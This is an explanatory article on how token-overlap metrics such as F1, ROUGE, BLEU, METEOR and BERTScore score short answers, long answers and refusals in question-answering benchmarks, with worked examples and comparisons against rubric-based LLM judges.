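# Scoring refusals and long answers: why token-overlap metrics mislead and when a rubric-based LLM judge is better

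## What the metrics count

A question-answering benchmark tests a language model on a set of questions, each paired with a gold answer, the reference answer supplied by the benchmark's makers. The model responds in free text, and a scorer, usually a short program, compares the response with the gold answer and returns a number between 0 and 1. Papers and leaderboards report the average of these numbers over all questions.

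Comparing a response with the gold answer is trivial for multiple-choice questions but harder for free text, because people can word one fact in many ways. The common shortcut is to give a response a higher score the more words it shares with the gold answer. Exact match, token F1, ROUGE, BLEU and METEOR all work this way and are called overlap metrics. Embedding metrics such as BERTScore instead compare learned vectors, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words.

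A scorer has to separate correct answers from wrong or unfounded ones, and justified abstentions from over-abstentions. Suppose a chat assistant that can search a user's old messages is asked "When did Maya move to Lisbon?", and the gold answer is "Maya moved to Lisbon in March 2021". If the messages contain the date, "March 2021" is correct, "June 2019" is wrong, and "I don't know" is an over-abstention, because the model declined a question it could have answered. If the messages don't contain the date, "I don't know" is a justified abstention and the best possible response, and any date the model gives is unfounded.

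Overlap and embedding metrics have little information to use here because they don't take the question as an input. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) defines a metric for generated text as a function of the reference and the candidate. Apart from the date, Maya's gold answer only repeats information from the question, but the formulas below can't discount those words, so they count "Lisbon" the same as "2021".

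### Short spans: exact match and token F1

Token F1 became popular in question answering through SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset of 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Every answer was a span, a run of words copied from the passage, and the researchers told crowdworkers to highlight the shortest span that answered the question. They claimed easier scoring as one benefit of this restriction. Every question had an answer, so systems never needed to abstain.

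They used two metrics. Exact match gives 1 if the response is identical to a gold answer and 0 otherwise. Token F1 treats both texts as bags of tokens, where a token is a word left over after some text clean-up and a bag ignores word order. Let o be the number of tokens the two texts share, p the number in the response and g the number in the gold answer. Then:

precision = o / p

recall = o / g

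token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2o / (p + g)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. The response "March 2021" has two tokens, the gold answer has seven, and they share two. Precision is 2/2 = 1, recall is 2/7 = 0.29, and F1 is 4/9 = 0.44. This fully correct answer scores below 0.5 only because it omits five tokens that a person answering the question would have no reason to repeat.

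With a single gold answer, the score depends on one annotator's wording. SQuAD reduces this dependence by providing at least three gold answers for each test question, and Rajpurkar and colleagues take the highest F1 over all of them. Adding "March 2021" as a second gold answer to Maya's question would raise the response's score from 0.44 to 1.

Even with the cushion, people do not score 100%. The researchers treated one crowdworker's answer as the response and the others as gold answers, and got a human exact match of 77.0% and a human F1 of 86.8% on the test set. Most of the mismatches came from phrases that one worker included and another left out, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Once the article is removed, these answers have two and four tokens and share two, for an F1 of 0.67. Human F1 also varied by answer type. On the development set, it was 95.4%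 for names of persons and 82.4% for verb phrases, which can be cut in more places. Some of the lost score therefore did not reflect errors, even on a dataset designed to keep answers short.

### Clean-up before counting

F1 depends on what counts as a token, and papers tend to put those choices in an appendix. In another invented example, the gold answer is "Sweden" and the response is "The country is Sweden". If all four words count, F1 is 2 × 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.40. SQuAD's metrics ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", which leaves three tokens and raises the F1 of the same response to 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.50.

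Other papers clean text differently before scoring. *Learning to Remember* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), which trains an agent to keep notes on long documents and conversations, lower-cases the text, deletes all ASCII punctuation and collapses repeated spaces, but keeps articles and does not convert numbers to a common form. The paper warns that deleting punctuation can alter decimals and negative numbers. Under these rules, "12.5" and "1.25" both become "125", so exact match accepts one for the other. A correct answer can also get an F1 of zero. If a response gives Maya's date as "2021-03", the date becomes the single token "202103", which matches nothing in the gold answer.

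"Exact match" has more than one meaning. *Learning to Remember* compares sets of tokens, ignoring order and repetition, so "Tom paid Maya" is an exact match for "Maya paid Tom". The two would not match if compared as whole strings, as the name suggests.

The same paper reports a substring match, which gives full marks if either cleaned string occurs anywhere inside the other. "March 2021" passes this test against Maya's gold sentence. So does "Lisbon", which does not answer the question, and so does the digit "2", because the match ignores word boundaries. A one-way version that checks only whether the response contains the gold answer would reject all three, including the correct answer, "March 2021".

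On Ledger-QA, a benchmark of questions about accumulated spending records, three systems in the paper had exact-match scores of 19.1%, 19.3% and 34.4%. Their substring-match scores were 42.6%, 42.5% and 43.4%, so a gap of about 15 points shrank to less than one. I would not take the close substring scores as evidence that the systems were equally good, because substring matching is so easy to pass.

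### Summaries: ROUGE

ROUGE was introduced in 2004 to evaluate automatic summaries. In *ROUGE*, Lin begins by noting that even simple manual judgements at the scale of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), an annual summarisation evaluation, would take more than 3,000 hours of human effort. ROUGE instead compares a system's summary with summaries that people wrote.

Its basic version, ROUGE-N, counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. With one gold answer it is simply recall:

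ROUGE-N = n-grams shared with the gold answer / n-grams in the gold answer

The response "March 2021" matches two of the seven words in the gold sentence, so its ROUGE-1 is 2/7 = 0.29. It matches one of the six two-word sequences, so its ROUGE-2 is 1/6 = 0.17.

ROUGE-L replaces fixed-length sequences with the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. It comes in three versions:

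recall R = LCS / g

precision P = LCS / p

F = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

The parameter β sets the weight of recall relative to precision. With β = 1, the F version becomes 2 × LCS / (p + g), which is token F1 with the added condition that matching tokens appear in the same order. DUC set β so high that only recall counted. The ROUGE-L of "March 2021" is 0.29 in the recall version and 0.44 in the F version with β = 1. If a paper reports "ROUGE-L" without naming the version, readers can't tell which one it used.

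Lin illustrates the role of word order with the reference "police killed the gunman". With β = 1, the candidate "police kill the gunman" has a ROUGE-L of 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" has 0.5. ROUGE-2 gives both candidates the same score because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L ranks them correctly, but still gives 0.5 to a sentence that reverses who killed whom. One reversed clause among many changes the score of a hundred-word summary only slightly, which is perhaps tolerable, but in a one-sentence answer that clause is the entire content.

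The emphasis on recall also suited the original setting. DUC asked for summaries of about 10, 50, 100, 200 or 400 words, which limited how much a system could raise its score by writing more, but chat responses have no such limit.

### Translation: BLEU and METEOR

IBM introduced BLEU in 2002 to evaluate machine translation. It measures n-gram precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference, usually for n from 1 to 4, and takes the geometric mean of the four values. Precision alone would favour very short outputs, so BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, which equals e^(1 − g/p) when the candidate's length p is less than the reference's length g.

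Banerjee and Lavie (2005) point out in *METEOR* that BLEU scores for single sentences can be meaningless, because BLEU uses a geometric mean, which is zero whenever one of its components is zero. IBM intended the metric for totals over a whole test set. In Maya's example, "March 2021" contains no three-word sequence, so standard BLEU without smoothing scores it zero. BLEU-1, which uses only single words and is common in question answering, scores it 0.08, a precision of 1 times a brevity penalty of e^(1 − 7/2).

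METEOR was their remedy. It first links words in the candidate to words in the reference, each word to at most one partner. A first pass links identical words, a second links words with the same stem ("computers" and "computer"), and a third links synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. Where several sets of links are equally large, METEOR keeps the one with the fewest crossings. Precision P and recall R are the linked shares of the candidate and the reference, and they combine as:

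Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

This is a weighted harmonic mean with nine tenths of the weight on recall. METEOR then groups the linked words into chunks, runs that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts, and lowers the score for fragmentation:

METEOR = Fmean × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³)

For "March 2021", P is 1 and R is 2/7, so Fmean is 20/65 = 0.31. The two matched words form one chunk, so the penalty is 0.5 × (1/2)³ = 0.06 and the final score is 0.29. This is lower than token F1 because METEOR gives more weight to recall. Later releases of METEOR made the weights adjustable and treated content words and function words differently, so a current package may return a different score for the same pair.

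METEOR's formula penalizes very short answers even when they are perfect. If the gold answer and the response are both "Sweden", there is one match in one chunk, so the penalty is 0.5 and the response scores 0.5. This hardly matters in translation, which METEOR was made for, because translated sentences are rarely one word long, but it often affects short factual answers.

The evidence for weighting recall heavily also comes from translation. Banerjee and Lavie found that on Chinese-to-English output, recall alone correlated at 0.941 with human judgements of whole systems, compared with 0.752 for precision alone and 0.964 for full METEOR. For individual sentences, METEOR's correlation dropped to 0.331 on Chinese and 0.347 on Arabic. A benchmark average resembles the whole-system case, but deciding whether one response is right resembles the sentence case, where METEOR was weak even in translation,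 the task it was designed for.

Put together, the overlap metrics give the same correct response every grade from nothing to full marks:

| Metric | Score of "March 2021" against "Maya moved to Lisbon in March 2021" |
| --- | --- |
| Exact match | 0 |
| Substring match, gold answer inside response | 0 |
| Substring match, either direction | 1 |
| Token F1 | 0.44 |
| ROUGE-1, recall | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-2, recall | 0.17 |
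| ROUGE-L, recall | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L, F with β = 1 | 0.44 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.08 |
| BLEU, n = 1 to 4, no smoothing | 0 |
| METEOR, original version | 0.29 |

### Vectors instead of words: BERTScore

Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR both prefer "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". Zhang and colleagues use this example to motivate BERTScore. Token F1 makes the same mistake, with 0.44 for the sentence about travel and 0.25 for the paraphrase. BERTScore keeps the structure of precision, recall and F1 but replaces the yes-or-no match between words with a degree of similarity:

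1. A tokeniser splits both texts into word pieces, which are whole words or fragments of rarer words.
2. A pretrained language model such as BERT or RoBERTa processes each text separately and produces one vector per piece. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "March" the month and "march" the verb have different vectors.
3. For every pair of pieces, one from each text, the program computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
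4. For recall, each piece of the gold answer takes its highest similarity to any piece of the response, and the program averages these maxima. For precision, each piece of the response takes its highest similarity to any piece of the gold answer.
5. The harmonic mean of the two averages is the BERTScore F1.

The matching is "greedy", meaning that each piece is paired with its best match even if other pieces share that match. METEOR's one-to-one links do not allow this. An optional setting gives rare pieces more influence by weighting each piece by −log of the share of gold answers in the test set that contain it.

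Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but raw BERTScores fall in a narrow band near the top. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is due to the geometry of the learned vectors. If a model's vectors all point in broadly similar directions, even unrelated words have a high cosine. Taking the maximum at each step raises the scores further, because only each piece's best match counts.

*BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT* rescales the scores to make them easier to read. For each language and model, it estimates a floor b by averaging the BERTScore of a million pairs of random, unrelated sentences from Common Crawl, a large archive of web text. The rescaled score is (score − b) / (1 − b). With a hypothetical floor of 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.50. The rescaling is linear, so it doesn't change any ranking.

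Soft matching helps Maya's answer less than one might hope. Suppose, again with invented similarities, that "March" and "2021" each match their counterparts at 0.95, and that the other five gold words, which have no counterpart in the response, match their nearest words at 0.80. Precision is 0.95, recall is 0.84 and F1 is 0.89, which looks good. After rescaling with the floor of 0.80, F1 drops to 0.47, almost the same as the token F1. Soft matching helps with synonyms, but the response still has to cover every word of the gold answer.

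Marking answers right or wrong with a similarity metric also requires a threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, tasks where it is natural to judge output as better or worse, but whether Maya moved in March is a yes-or-no question. In *Towards Robust Evaluation*, a review of 52 question-answering datasets and 20 evaluation techniques, Srivastava and Memon (2024) note that similarity metrics do not measure truth, and they cite work in which the results changed with the threshold.

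### How the metrics reached chat-style answers

The datasets in Srivastava and Memon's review suggest that as answers grew longer, benchmark makers borrowed existing metrics from summarisation and translation. Datasets with short answers, such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, followed SQuAD in using exact match and F1. MS MARCO, a set of questions from Microsoft's search logs with answers that human editors wrote in their own words, came with ROUGE-L and BLEU-1. ELI5, with 272,000 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, used three versions of ROUGE. One study in the review recommended METEOR for generated answers because it correlated best with human judgement among the metrics compared. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) describes long-form benchmarks as still generally reliant on comparison with human-written references, using ROUGE, BLEU,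 BERTScore and similar metrics.

Benchmarks for chat assistants with long-term memory use the same metrics. LoCoMo, a widely used one, has 1,540 questions about ten long conversations, each spread over many sessions. *Mem++* (Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues, 2026) reports token F1 and BLEU-1 on LoCoMo alongside scores from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade the answers. Its results on temporal questions like Maya's are hard to reconcile with the idea that F1 measures correctness. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the answers, the paper's memory system, Mem++, beat a rival called Nemori on judge score, 81.4 to 77.6, but lost on F1, 41.7 to 57.7. With GPT-4o mini, the F1 of Mem++ rose to 56.9, level with Nemori, while its judge score fell to 76.9. Yehia and colleagues attribute the F1 gap to how the answers were phrased, not to what the system retrieved. I find that convincing, since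 changing the model that wrote the answers closed the gap.

*Learning to Remember* gives a starker example on SQuAD, where token F1 is a standard metric. Zhang and colleagues fed SQuAD passages to several memory systems and scored the free-form answers with both an LLM judge and token-overlap metrics. Mem-α, a system that learns what to store, scored 81.9% with the judge but 0% on exact match and 5.2% on token F1. A plain retrieval baseline scored 25.4% with the judge and 5.3% on token F1. On Banking77, where the answer is a short category label, Mem-α scored 83% on all three metrics. The judge may well be wrong on some of the SQuAD answers, but it would have to be wrong on more than half of them for the two systems to be as close in accuracy as they are in F1.

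## How answer length moves the score

Extra words can raise or lower an overlap score, depending on how often they match the gold answer, how high the score already is and how heavily the metric weights recall. This is why people who test chat assistants find that long correct answers score close to zero on token F1, while people who study paragraph-length answers find that a model can raise its ROUGE score by writing more.

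### The break-even rate for added words

Token F1 is 2o / (p + g), where the response has p tokens, the gold answer has g and they share o. Suppose the model adds k words, and m of them match gold tokens that the response had not yet covered. Then:

new F1 = 2(o + m) / (p + g + k)

This is higher than the old F1 when m × (p + g) is greater than o × k, or equivalently when

m / k > o / (p + g) = F1 / 2

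Adding words to a response raises its token F1 exactly when the share of added words that match the gold answer is more than half the current F1. Against the gold answer "Maya moved to Lisbon in March 2021", the response "March 2021" has an F1 of 0.44, so its break-even rate is 0.22, or two matches in every nine added words. "In March 2021" adds one matching word, which raises F1 to 0.60, while "March 2021, I think" adds two words that don't match, which lowers it to 0.36, even though all three responses give the same date.

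METEOR is far more tolerant of extra words. Its main component, Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P), simplifies once P = o/p and R = o/g go into it:

Fmean = 10o / (p + 9g)

The same algebra puts the break-even rate at o / (p + 9g), a tenth of the current Fmean. For "March 2021", with an Fmean of 0.31, one new match offsets 31 added words that don't match. METEOR's fragmentation penalty can reduce the gain if the new matches are scattered.

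Both results follow from one rule. For any F-score with recall weight β, the break-even rate is the current score divided by 1 + β². Token F1 has β = 1, and METEOR's Fmean has β = 3. With β = 0 the score is pure precision, so new words raise it only if they match at a higher rate than the existing ones. As β grows, the score approaches pure recall and the break-even rate approaches zero. Appending words to a response therefore never lowers its score on the original ROUGE, which measures pure recall.

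Extra words also can't make a response fail a substring match that checks whether it contains the gold answer. They can under the two-way version in *Learning to Remember*, which also passes a response if the gold answer contains it. If the gold answer is a longer date that includes "March 2021", the response "March 2021" passes, but "March 2021, I think" fails because neither string contains the other.

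### Short gold answers and long ones

Two texts can't share more tokens than the shorter one contains, so F1 can't exceed 2 × min(p, g) / (p + g), where p and g are the token counts of the two texts.

Suppose a user asks which country Maya grew up in, and the gold answer is "Sweden". The assistant replies, "According to what you told me last spring, your friend Maya grew up in Sweden before she moved to Lisbon." The reply is correct, but only one of its 20 words matches the gold answer, so its F1 is 2/21, or 0.095. No 20-word reply could score higher. The single word "Sweden" would score 1, and each word added to it lowers the score because the gold answer has no other tokens to match.

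With a sentence-long gold answer, the ceiling works against short replies. "March 2021" gets 0.44, the maximum for two words against seven. A longer reply has more room, and it can use that room on words from the question:

| Response to "When did Maya move to Lisbon?" | Correct? | Token F1 | METEOR | ROUGE-1, recall | BLEU-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2021 | yes | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
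| Maya moved to Lisbon in March 2021 after leaving her job | yes | 0.78 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| June 2019 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maya moved to Lisbon in June 2019 | no | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Maya moved to Lisbon in June 2019 after leaving her job | no | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The last reply gets the date wrong and adds a detail nobody asked for, yet it scores higher than "March 2021" on all four metrics. Its five matching words, "Maya moved to Lisbon in", only restate the question. Adding "after leaving her job" lowers F1 from 0.71 to 0.56 because none of the four words match, but it lowers METEOR by only 0.04 and doesn't change recall.

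Replacing the right date with the wrong one in the 11-word reply lowers F1 by 0.22. The two correct replies, one a phrase and the other a sentence, differ by 0.33. In this example, F1 depends more on whether the answer is a phrase or a sentence than on whether the date is right.

### Paragraph-length answers

ELI5's gold answers are long explanations, so short replies are at a disadvantage and off-topic padding carries little penalty. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) tested how high a system could score on ROUGE-L without answering the question. One baseline copied the question five times. The other returned a random answer from the training set, which was written in the style of ELI5 but was about something else.

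| Output on the ELI5 validation set | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- |
| Random training answer | 16.2 |
| RAG, a system that retrieves documents and then writes | 16.1 |
| BART + DPR, another retrieval system | 18.5 |
| Question copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer, scored against the other human answers | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' own system | 24.4 |

The copied question beat both retrieval systems. On the hidden test set it still beat RAG, 16.9 to 14.1, and came within half a point of BART + DPR. The researchers' own system topped the public leaderboard and outscored the human answers, so they asked volunteers to choose between its answers and the human ones. In 203 comparisons, the volunteers preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, with the rest ties. The ROUGE-L score for human answers may be somewhat too low, since Reddit users can read earlier answers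 and may avoid repeating them, but that would not explain why the volunteers so consistently preferred the lower-scoring answers.

Krishna and colleagues also tested the effect of length directly by cutting their system's answers short. Full answers averaged 187 tokens and scored 24.4. Keeping only the first half lowered the score to 23.4, and keeping only the first tenth, about 18 tokens, lowered it to 17.4. When they repeated the 18-token openings until they were as long as the original answers, the score rose only to 18.2. Extra length therefore helped mostly when it added new words. The break-even rule implies this, since a repeated word gains nothing unless the gold answer repeats it too.

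Answer length may explain much of the researchers' leaderboard lead over BART, a model without retrieval. They beat BART by 2.6 points on the test set, with answers three times as long as samples from a public BART demo, which averaged 59 words. Cutting their answers to about 56 tokens lowered their validation score by 2.2 points. The comparison is rough because the demo was not the same system as the leaderboard entry.

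*An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) later found the opposite trend. Xian and colleagues collected 5,236 answers from seven language models on three datasets and sorted them by length into five equal groups. ROUGE-L and BERTScore both fell as answers got longer. The two findings are compatible because the scores depend on an answer's length relative to the gold answer. Krishna and colleagues shortened answers that had to match whole paragraphs, while Xian and colleagues compared chat models' answers with one reference set per dataset and noted that the reference's length influences the metrics. Because their grouping is observational, longer answers may come from different models or harder questions, so the trend does not reliably show how lengthening a single answer would change its score.

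The same study also measured style by the average rarity of an answer's words. On two of the datasets, ANTIQUE and WikiEval, ROUGE-L and BERTScore were strongly related to word rarity, but human ratings had no clear link to it. So a model's vocabulary can change its score even where people see no difference in quality.

How much these biases matter depends on the questions. On WikiEval, which has factual questions with closed answers, the rank correlation between ROUGE-L and human ratings ranged from 0.44 to 0.75 across the seven models. On ANTIQUE, which has open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, it ranged from −0.14 to 0.29. The correlations for BERTScore fell in almost the same ranges. An overlap score can be a fair guide when good answers resemble each other, but it was nearly useless on ANTIQUE.

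METEOR's low break-even rate may explain an odd result in *EmbGen* (Lenin, Nicastro and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating training questions from documents. *EmbGen* compares an untuned Llama 3 model with versions trained on synthetic data. On Wikitext-10, a set of ten unrelated articles, the untuned model had the highest METEOR score, 0.269. It also had the lowest ROUGE-L score, 0.170, in the comparison at the smaller of two training budgets. An LLM judge with a rubric counted none of its answers as correct, compared with 3% to 7% for the trained versions. The judge also gave it the lowest mark for relevance, a criterion that covers unnecessary information. One would expect this pattern from long, padded answers, but differences in vocabulary could also have contributed, and Lenin and colleagues did not set out to isolate length.

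### Why BERTScore shares part of the problem

BERTScore still averages over every piece of both texts, so added pieces lower precision whenever their average similarity to the gold answer is below that of the existing pieces. Explanatory words usually lower it because they have no close counterpart in a short gold answer. Extra text leaves recall unchanged or raises it, because each gold piece keeps its best match unless the added text contains a closer one. Recall can still change slightly because the added context shifts the vectors.

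The invented similarities from the earlier BERTScore example, 0.95 for a word with a counterpart and 0.80 for one without, give a rough idea of how much length lowers the score. The 20-word reply about Sweden gets a raw score of 0.87, or 0.36 after rescaling with a floor of 0.80. Even the rescaled score is much higher than the reply's token F1 of 0.095, but the one-word reply gets 1.

The wrong Maya reply also still scores higher than the correct "March 2021". Month names occur in similar contexts, as do years, so their vectors may well be close. If "June" matches "March" at 0.90 and "2019" matches "2021" at 0.90, the wrong 11-word reply gets a rescaled score of 0.55, compared with 0.47 for "March 2021". These numbers are invented, but Xian and colleagues measured a length effect in practice. BERTScore fell as answers got longer, much as ROUGE-L did.

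### Substring match and reasoning text

Substring match seems to avoid this problem because it checks only whether the response contains the gold string. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reports that *MemoryAgentBench*, a test of memory in language-model agents, uses substring match as the primary metric for two of the abilities it tests, accurate retrieval and conflict resolution. The paper describes the metric as more lenient than exact match when a short fact appears inside a longer answer.

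Substring match becomes more lenient as responses get longer, because a longer text has more chances to contain the gold string. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *MEMLENS*, a benchmark of 789 questions about long conversations with images, that substring match inflates scores when a model's reasoning happens to mention the gold string. They let ordinary models write up to 2,048 tokens and "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, up to 16,384.

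When a question has a binary answer, a model that discusses both options before choosing will have written the gold answer even if it chooses the wrong one. Dates can cause the same error. The reply "Maya moved to Lisbon in March 2021 or June 2019" passes because it contains the full gold sentence, although it leaves the date unresolved. A scorer can avoid some of these errors by discarding the reasoning and testing only the final answer, but it would still accept the reply with two dates.

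Substring match can also be too strict, so its errors don't always inflate scores. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) trained a Llama 3 model to absorb documents, then graded its answers with both an LLM judge, which accepted 88.4%, and substring match, which accepted 69.1%. The paper gives "6" versus "six" as an example of a difference that only the judge can overlook. When the model could also retrieve passages, its score rose by 1.6 points under the judge and 9.0 under substring match. The paper explains that a model can copy the wording of retrieved passages. Most of the gain under substring match may therefore have come from better copying.

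### One model, three prompts

In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a large length effect on LoCoMo, a chat benchmark. They gave GPT-4o mini the full conversations and changed only the instructions for answering. Average F1 was 18.7% with the prompt from the paper on SimpleMem, a memory system. It was 36.1% with the LoCoMo paper's own prompt and 52.9% with a prompt for terse answers.

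The swing in F1 is 34 points. The ten methods in the paper's main comparison span 21.5 points on LoCoMo, though that comparison used a different model and an LLM judge instead of F1. If two papers use different answering prompts, their F1 scores can differ by more than the scores of good and bad memory systems do.

Chen and colleagues attribute the swing entirely to verbosity, which could be enough to explain it. Suppose the model answers 60% of questions correctly under every prompt, and wrong answers score zero. The correct answers then need a mean F1 of 0.88 to produce an average of 52.9%, and 0.31 to produce an average of 18.7%. A reply that contains the whole gold answer scores 0.31 when it is about 5.4 times as long as that answer. For a three-word gold answer, that is a 16-word sentence, which is an ordinary reply from a chat model.

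The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because the prompts could also have changed which answers were right. Room to reason may help a model work out a date from "last Tuesday", and an instruction to be brief may make it drop half of a two-part answer. A prompt can also specify how to write dates, which changes the overlap without changing the length. Chen and colleagues report only F1 for the three prompts. Judging the same three sets of answers for correctness would show whether the prompts changed that too.

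A comparison of two metrics on the same answers makes a large wording effect plausible. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) scored one set of LoCoMo answers with both token F1 and a GPT-4o mini judge, and the two scores differed by 27.5 points when averaged over question categories. Because the answers were identical, differences in their correctness can't explain the gap. Part of it may come from leniency, since the judge was told to accept any answer whose key facts matched. Wording still probably accounts for most of the 34 points, though the experiment can't show that it accounts for them entirely.

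### Asking for short answers

One defence of F1 is that a benchmark can ask for short answers, as many do. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), which tests memory in personalised healthcare, found that LoCoMo's official prompts encourage needlessly long responses and added an instruction to be concise. *RecMem* (2026), a paper on a memory system, notes that many LoCoMo evaluations set length limits, such as fewer than five words.

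Others let the model answer freely and shorten the result afterwards. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) uses a language model to cut each answer to the shortest string that still answers the question, so a sentence about the user's degree becomes "Business Administration". *H-Mem* (2026) simplifies answers only for F1 and gives its LLM judge the original text, so the benchmark still tests the answers that users would see.

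Shortening each reply to its bare answer before scoring fixes much of the problem. The 20-word reply about Sweden becomes "Sweden", and its F1 rises from 0.095 to 1. The wrong reply about Maya becomes "June 2019", and its F1 falls from 0.56 to 0, which correctly places it below "March 2021". Benchmarks that still use F1 should at least shorten replies this way.

But a short answer scores well only if the gold answer is also short. "March 2021" gets only 0.44 against Maya's sentence. This becomes a problem when a benchmark sets a pass mark on F1, as *MedMemoryBench* does by counting a response as correct if its F1 is at least 0.5. Given the length ceiling, a response can pass only if it is between a third and three times as long as the gold answer. "March 2021" is therefore too short to pass, but the wrong 11-word reply passes with an F1 of 0.56.

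Also shortening the gold answer to "March 2021" fixes that case, but it lets a reply with the wrong year pass. "March 2019" now shares one of two tokens with the gold answer and scores exactly 0.5, which is enough to pass.

Shortening an answer doesn't fix differences in format. In an example from *RecMem*, the gold answer is "16 March, 2023" and the model writes "2023-03-16", so cutting the reply down to the date doesn't help, as with "2021-03" earlier. *RecMem* kept the word limits on LoCoMo to make its results comparable with earlier ones, but dropped them on LongMemEval-S, another memory benchmark, to avoid marking down valid answers that ran over.

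Extracting the final answer can also fail. In *Learning to Remember*, Zhang and colleagues take the final answer from a marked box if the model provides one. If that answer is an explanation, it can satisfy their judge but still score poorly on overlap. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) reads the last line that begins with "Answer:" and counts a response without such a line as empty, so a correct answer in the wrong layout gets zero.

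That audit also recommends settling the answer format before testing any change to the memory, because scores for full responses and extracted answers differed. It re-scored saved LoCoMo answers from an experiment that compared a baseline set of memory notes with a fuller set plus extra instructions. On the extracted answers, the fuller version scored 0.04 points lower than the baseline in one run, 0.70 lower in another, and 0.27 higher in a replication that fixed the answer format in advance. All three confidence intervals included zero, and the audit withdrew an earlier, stronger interpretation.

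A language model used as the simplifier is given the question and may correct, distort or drop part of the answer, and the scorer then grades the simplifier's text. This method also requires an extra model call for every response, so it loses much of the low cost and repeatability that make F1 attractive.

Some questions have no short answer to extract. ELI5 includes questions like what causes traffic, and Krishna and colleagues note that these have many plausible answers. Cutting a good explanation down to five words would remove most of what a grader needs to assess.

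## How correct refusals are scored

When the text doesn't answer a question, a correct refusal can be worded in many ways. If the user's old messages never mention when Maya moved to Lisbon, "I don't know" is correct, but so are "You never told me that" and dozens of other sentences. Benchmarks differ in what they store as the gold answer for such questions: an empty string, a fixed word, a whole sentence, a phrase the response must contain, or nothing at all. Depending on that choice, a correct refusal can get full marks or zero, and it can also score lower than an invented date.

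### An empty string or a fixed word

SQuAD 2.0 adds more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to the original dataset, and the task includes abstaining on them, according to the SQuAD project page. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), which introduced SQuAD 2.0, required these questions to look relevant to the passage, because otherwise a system could spot them by checking whether they shared words with it.

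The official scoring script, which Hugging Face hosts, accepts only responses to these questions that are empty after clean-up. Its F1 function returns 1 if both the cleaned response and the cleaned gold answer are empty, and 0 if only one of them is. "I don't know", "N/A" and "unanswerable" all leave some text after clean-up, so they score 0, the same as "June 2019". The response "The." scores 1 because the clean-up deletes punctuation and articles.

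This rule works for a system that can pick either a span from the passage or nothing, but a chat model normally writes a sentence. A system can also submit its estimated probability that each question is unanswerable. If that probability is above a chosen threshold, the script treats the response as an abstention, whatever its text. The default threshold is 1, which no probability can exceed, so the option has no effect unless the user lowers it. The script can also search for the threshold that gives the highest total score, but because the search uses the gold labels, that score is too optimistic as an estimate for new questions.

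A system that returned an empty answer to every question would score about a third on the whole dataset, because about a third of the questions are unanswerable. The script also reports scores for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, and this system would get 0% on the answerable ones and 100% on the unanswerable ones.

Other benchmarks store a fixed word as the gold answer. Qasper, a dataset of questions about research papers, uses "unanswerable". The bare word gets a token F1 of 1, "This question is unanswerable" gets 0.40, and "The paper doesn't say" gets 0. Telling the model which word to use solves most of the problem, but the score then also measures how well the model follows formatting instructions. An invented answer normally scores 0 against an empty string or a fixed word, so it can tie with a correct refusal but not beat it.

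### A sentence as the gold answer

When the gold answer is a whole sentence, a made-up answer can score higher than a correct refusal. Suppose the gold answer is "The conversation does not mention when Maya moved to Lisbon". SQuAD's clean-up drops "The", which leaves nine tokens. Five of them, "when Maya moved to Lisbon", restate the question.

| Response | Correct refusal? | Tokens | Shared | Token F1 |
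| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I don't know | yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The conversation doesn't say when she moved | yes | 6 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Maya moved to Lisbon in June 2019 | no | 7 | 4 | 0.50 |
| There is no mention of when Maya moved to Lisbon | yes | 10 | 6 | 0.63 |
| The conversation does mention when Maya moved to Lisbon: June 2019 | no | 10 | 8 | 0.84 |

The three refusals are equally correct, but two score below the invented answer "Maya moved to Lisbon in June 2019" and one scores above it. The last response claims the opposite of the gold answer and gets the highest score, because "not" is only one of nine tokens. With a pass mark of 0.5, like the one in *MedMemoryBench*, both invented answers would pass and two of the three refusals would fail.

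Adding more gold refusals and taking the highest F1, as SQuAD does for answerable questions, would fix the scores of correct refusals but not those of invented answers. If "I don't know" were also a gold answer, that response would score 1. The invented answers would still score 0.50 and 0.84, because adding gold answers can't lower the highest F1.

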